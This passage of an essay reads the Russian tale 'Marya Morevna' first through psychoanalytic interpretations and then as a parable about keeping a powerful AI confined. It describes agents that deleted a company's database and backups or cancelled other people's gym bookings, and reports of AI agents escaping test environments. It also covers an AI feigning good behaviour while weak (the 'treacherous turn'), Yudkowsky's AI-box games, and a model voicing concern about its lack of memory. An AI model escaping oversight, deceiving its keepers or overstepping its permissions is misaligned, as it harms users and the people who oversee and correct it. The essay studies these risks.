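Kornilyev reads the Koschei tales as Freudian family drama, in which Koschei is the domineering father who keeps the woman for himself and Ivan is the son who rebels. Kornilyev says water in dreams stands for the unconscious, so by giving Koschei a drink, Ivan restores his father's will over his own mind. On this reading, Ivan's mistake is a kind of surrender, made out of a son's sympathy.

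He supports this by noting that Koschei is always old enough to be Ivan's father and seems to know Ivan already. In one tale Koschei comes home, smells a visitor and asks the captive woman whether it was her son. The main weakness is that little of this fits No. 159. Kornilyev says the woman is usually Koschei's daughter or Ivan's mother, but Marya is a stranger whom Ivan meets on a journey. Ivan's actual father dies at the beginning. Koschei doesn't recognize anyone's smell either, and his horse has to tell him who has taken Marya. Nazirov mentions a Siberian variant in which Ivan is Koschei's son-in-law, but that is also a different telling.

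Abassy keeps closer to this tale but focuses more on Marya than on Ivan. She uses Carl Jung's idea of archetypes, images he thought all people share, and reads Marya as a woman warrior who has taken on the man's role and is lonely as a result. Marya picks her husband, takes him to her kingdom, makes the rules and goes to war while he looks after the house. In this reading, the closet holds her secret and water stands for feeling. The twelve chains stand for fighting and for refusing to see the world through emotion, and they hold Marya captive as well as Koschei.

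Abassy's reading gives the clearest explanation of why a kind act should cause a disaster. She thinks a tale of this kind needs the good deed to bring a loss, because the loss sends Ivan out to acquire the qualities he lacks, though she admits that common sense would call him naive or simply stupid for giving Koschei water. The text plainly reverses the roles in the marriage. It also shows that Koschei doesn't lock Marya up, and she runs out to meet Ivan when he arrives. Abassy uses this detail to argue that Marya's captivity is partly inward.

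The symbols are harder to accept. If the chains stand for Marya's captivity, breaking them should free her, but it lets Koschei kidnap her. The teller never suggests that she is lonely or unhappy as a warrior. Abassy takes the water to mean feeling and Kornilyev takes it to mean the unconscious, and nothing in the tale supports one reading over the other.

Abassy also misreads a passage she relies on. To support her claim that nobody in the tale hurries, she says that Koschei grows the wheat and eats the bread before he sets off after the runaways. In the text, his horse only boasts that they would have time to do this, and Koschei gallops off at once.

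## The tale as a parable of releasing a confined AI

No published work in English, Russian or Serbian seems to treat "Marya Morevna" as a parable about AI. Doing so therefore means applying a general argument about boxed AI to a story that people told for other reasons. A boxed AI is a system that people let act on the world only through narrow channels they control.

Scholars have linked AI and Russian folktales in other ways. Čenys (2025), in *Искусственный интеллект как волшебный помощник в романе В. Пелевина «iPhuck 10»* ("Artificial intelligence as a magical helper in V. Pelevin's novel *iPhuck 10*"), matches the novel's AI, a police algorithm that also writes fiction, to Propp's character type of the hero's helper, which is nearly the opposite of Koschei's role. Research on "Bash Chelik", the tale's Serbian relative, addresses other questions. Cerović, in *Srbska narodna pravljica*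 ("The Serbian folktale"), takes structural, psychoanalytic and sociological approaches to it.

### A robot on twelve chains

The closest match is a cartoon. *Open source and the Morevna project* (Willis, 2010) reports that in mid-2008 the animator Konstantin Dmitriev began a film of "Marya Morevna" set in the future and made entirely with free software. Dmitriev's later fundraising page, *Morevna*, describes Koschei as a "battle robot" whom Ivan unleashes by mistake.

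In the Morevna Project's *Screenplay*, Marya gives Ivan her keys but tells him not to use one of them. When he asks why, she stamps her foot and says he just shouldn't. He goes down to the cellar for a drink, hears a cry for help behind an iron door, and finds a robot, Koschei, hanging from twelve chains. Ivan shouts in fright but soon admires the engineering. Koschei asks for something to drink, and when Ivan offers his own bottle, Koschei explains that he meant gasoline. One can is enough for Koschei to tear the chains apart. Later Baba Yaga, who in this version used to work at a government research centre, asks who controls the robot. Ivan says that nobody seems to, and she realises with horror that Koschei has escaped.

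Changing water to fuel makes the prisoner's dependence on his keeper clear. The freed robot still needs fuel and has to break off a fight with some helicopters when he runs low, but by then he has his own supply. But because there is only a single can, concessions can't add up. The characters also never discuss how to confine such a machine. The screenplay shows that someone has imagined Koschei as a machine with a will of its own, but it contains no argument about AI.

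### Boxes, demons and Pandora

The argument comes from writing about AI, not from the tale. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, tested the claim that people could safely keep a very intelligent AI in a box and talk to it. He played the AI over text chat, and volunteers who were sure they could refuse to release it played the keeper. The first two let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes and won one. He kept the conversations secret, so the games show that some people change their minds, but not why. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed confining AI at length in *Superintelligence* (2014) and also considered the human keeper a weak point.

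Yudkowsky's volunteers knew they were deciding whether to release the AI. Ivan never faces that decision, because Koschei asks only for a drink. The tale therefore illustrates a slightly different worry, that a keeper might release a prisoner without agreeing to.

Koschei is also a better image for releasing a confined AI than Pandora, the usual choice. The World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* (2018) opens with the complaint that someone almost always brings up Pandora in discussions of AI, and calls the myth a cliché. Pandora does all the damage by opening the container, whereas the harm in the Russian tale comes only from what Ivan gives the prisoner after opening the closet.

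Some critics dislike all such images. Chess's *A Demon in a Box?* begins with a wine cabinet that Kevin Mannis listed on eBay in 2003. He claimed it held a dybbuk, a malicious spirit, and had brought him bad luck. In 2021 he admitted he had made the story up, but some believers still thought the cabinet was cursed. Chess, who teaches media studies, hears the same kind of talk about AI. Elon Musk compared creating it to summoning a demon, and Bostrom compared it to creating a genie. She quotes writers who think companies promote the idea of superintelligence to attract investors, and she worries that the image of a demon distracts people from the power of those who build the boxes and decide what goes into them.

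Now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, it is much harder to believe that powerful AI is mostly a sales pitch. But Chess's point about power doesn't depend on that suspicion, and it applies to the tale. A listener focused on fearing Koschei may forget about Marya, who keeps a man without water for ten years and explains herself to nobody. And Ivan finds Koschei in a closet, whereas AI companies build the AI they confine and sell access to it.

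### The argument step by step

Stated without the folktale, the argument runs like this:

1. The prisoner will be dangerous if it gets free.
2. Its strength depends on something that its keeper controls.
3. Each of its requests looks small and humane.
4. What it receives adds up to a threshold that the keeper cannot see.
5. Nobody can undo its release.

The parable's lesson is that the keeper should refuse the first request, but this follows only if the keeper loses little by refusing. Ivan would lose little because he needs nothing from Koschei, but an AI's keeper usually needs something from the AI.

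Anyone who grew up with Russian tales knows that Koschei is dangerous as soon as the teller names him. An AI's keeper can't be sure what goals the system will turn out to have, and folktales also contain captives, such as Iron John, who reward the person who frees them. A defender of the argument can reply that even a one-in-ten chance that the prisoner is a Koschei may justify refusing him water. Bostrom also argued that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious, because staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any goal.

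Koschei is a poor image for another danger, that an AI will do the job it was given in a way nobody wanted. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The paper compares such systems to genies, who grant a wish exactly as the wisher worded it. Koschei takes no orders, so his story can't illustrate the danger of wording them badly. If most of the harm from AI comes about in this way, the story of King Midas is a better parable.

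The prisoner's dependence on the keeper seems easier to match. An AI system needs chips, electricity and access to networks, accounts and tools, all of which its keepers can withhold. But water restores Koschei's strength, whereas permission to send email doesn't make an AI any cleverer. Most of its ability comes from training, before it can ask anyone for anything, and developers make each new model more capable because they want a better product. The tale would be a closer match if Marya fed Koschei herself to get more work out of him, then went to war and left Ivan to guard the door.

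A strong enough prisoner may not need a gift to escape. AI agents left their test environments in 2026, among them an unreleased OpenAI model in July. Raghavan and Schneier mention no persuaded keeper in their account of the July case, so the model is more like a Koschei who breaks his chains before anyone gives him water. The case is good evidence that confinement can fail, but we can learn little from it about kindness or small concessions.

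Ivan could not measure how close Koschei was to the threshold, while a company can test what an AI can do before connecting it to anything, then extend its access in stages. If the tests are good, they give gradual warning, like the hoops of the Serbian barrel, which burst one at a time. Bostrom thought that such signs could mislead. A system that wanted to get out and understood its situation would have reason to behave well while it was weak, so early good behaviour would not distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. He called the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn". Koschei's behaviour during the first two buckets resembles this, except that the teller gives no sign that Koschei is pretending.

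A keeper can also make the gains temporary, for instance by giving an AI agent a password for one afternoon and then cancelling it. This gives the keeper a partial advantage over Ivan, but cancelling the password doesn't remove anything the agent copied or sent out while it worked.

### Pity and model welfare

AI agents get most of their powers because people find it convenient to grant them. Raghavan and Schneier note that current agents use real accounts and credentials, and can buy things, deploy code and move money. Nobody grants these powers out of compassion. Granting the humane request in the tale is more like a smaller set of decisions, about how to treat AI systems in case they can suffer.

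Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) calls it an open question whether people should be concerned about the experiences of AI models. Later that year, Lawfare reported, the company let its model Claude end conversations that caused it "apparent distress". On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research.

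Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is a mistake. In an earlier essay quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that AI must not "trigger human empathy circuits" by claiming to suffer or to want a life of its own. After the ban, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...* (2026), he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" and argued that models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* covered a similar criticism he made in June and pointed out that Microsoft competes with Anthropic. His argument is worth checking carefully for that reason, though the competition does little to discredit it.

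His worry about empathy closely fits Ivan's situation, since Ivan hears that a prisoner is suffering and gives him a drink he would not otherwise have given. The worry about training has no counterpart in the tale, because Ivan doesn't teach Koschei that he deserves a drink.

The ban doesn't seem to be a small concession like the bucket of water, because it doesn't appear to bring Claude closer to getting free. It limits what users may do to Claude and gives Claude no new access to anything, so it is more like a rule against beating Koschei. The ability to end a conversation is a kind of power, but a model that uses it has one fewer channel to the outside world. Suleyman could answer that the real danger is that people who get used to protecting an AI from abuse will find it harder to refuse when it asks for something important. He may be right, but someone would have to study how those people's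 attitudes change to find out.

Because thirst was part of Koschei's prison, Ivan could not relieve him without strengthening him. An AI company can often relieve an AI without strengthening it, as Anthropic's ban seems to do. In those cases, kindness does not weaken security.

Some requests will still combine the two. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that, in a welfare assessment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised concerns about its lack of memory or continuity. A lasting memory might relieve that concern, but it would also let the model carry plans and information from one conversation to the next. Of the examples here, this is the closest to Koschei's request for water, and a keeper would have to weigh it without knowing whether the model has a real need.

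### Could anyone undo the release?

The end of the tale contradicts the claim that nobody can undo a release, because Ivan kills Koschei and takes Marya home. The tale works as a warning about irreversible mistakes only if it stops when Koschei flies out of the window.

A defender can reply that Ivan was unusually lucky. He would have stayed dead in the barrel if his brothers-in-law hadn't been able to revive him, and Koschei would have kept catching him if he hadn't got a better horse. Koschei also spared him the first two times only because he felt he owed Ivan something. People who lost control of a very capable AI might have none of these advantages.

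The nearest counterpart to the horse would be another AI, stronger than the one that escaped and willing to help catch it. The Morevna Project's screenplay has much the same idea. Baba Yaga's workshop contains rows of robots that look like Koschei, and she gives Ivan a small Soviet car that turns into a giant fighting robot. He gets into it without knowing what it is, and it happens to be on his side. A real keeper could not count on that luck and would need to know beforehand that the second AI was safer than the first. But a keeper who could already reliably tell safe systems from dangerous ones would have had less need to confine the first AI.

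How much people can undo after an escape probably depends on how capable the system is. People evidently recovered from the escapes of 2026, since they wrote about them soon afterwards. That is reassuring about those systems, but it is much weaker evidence that people could recover from the escape of a stronger one.

Even if all five premises held, an AI's keeper would have trouble acting on the conclusion. Marya can leave Koschei in the closet forever because she wants nothing from him. Companies build AI systems to use them, and a system that receives no questions or data is useless. Some people think that nobody should build very powerful AI at all, but whether to build it is an earlier question than what to give it once it is confined.

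For a keeper who does want something from the prisoner, whether to grant a request depends on the chance of a release and on how much harm it would do compared with the good an answer does. Suppose each answered request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a release, independently of the others, and a release would do 1,000 times as much harm as one answer does good. Then the expected harm from an answer is a tenth of the good it does, so the keeper should grant the request. After a thousand answers, the chance that a release has happened is almost 10%, but the answers have still done roughly ten times as much good as the expected harm. If a release would instead do more than 10,000 times as much harm as an answer does good, the advice to refuse is correct, even for the first request.

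This leaves out how small concessions build on one another, which would make later requests riskier. But it shows that people who agree about the structure of the argument can still disagree about the estimates it needs of the risk and the harm, which Afanasyev's tale can't provide.

### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky himself warned against relying on stories in this way. In a 2007 blog post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people who discuss AI often begin with a film or a novel, as if it were a record of something that had happened. Storytellers choose events that make a good story, whether or not they are likely. He thought a story could mislead even people who know it is invented, because they start from its picture of the future and adjust too little.

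"Marya Morevna" illustrates the problem. Characters in tales always break prohibitions, so Koschei's escape is not evidence of how often real keepers fail. Neither is the number of buckets, since Russian storytellers repeat most things three times. The lesson also depends on which tale is chosen. In Afanasyev's No. 125, another prisoner begs for water and escapes, but a reader could conclude from it that kindness to captives is rewarded.

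A parable can still make the parts of an argument easier to see. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer invents one to illustrate a view of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims people want it to pursue. Humans faithfully serve colonies of ants and kill an anteater for them. Later the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, and the humans carry on with their tasks, not especially troubled. The story gives the reader a concrete example of a servant who does the job well and still fails the master, though it isn't evidence about AI.

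Conitzer could design that story to fit its purpose. Some parts of a folktale never fit, and the mismatch can be useful. Ivan's better horse shows that the argument depends on there being no rescue, and Marya's indifference to Koschei shows that whoever refuses must have little to lose by it. The buckets also suggest a practical question for anyone about to approve a request from an AI system, or from a user on its behalf. Ivan considered only what he would lose by giving Koschei the water. He could have asked what Koschei would be able to do after drinking it that he could not do before.
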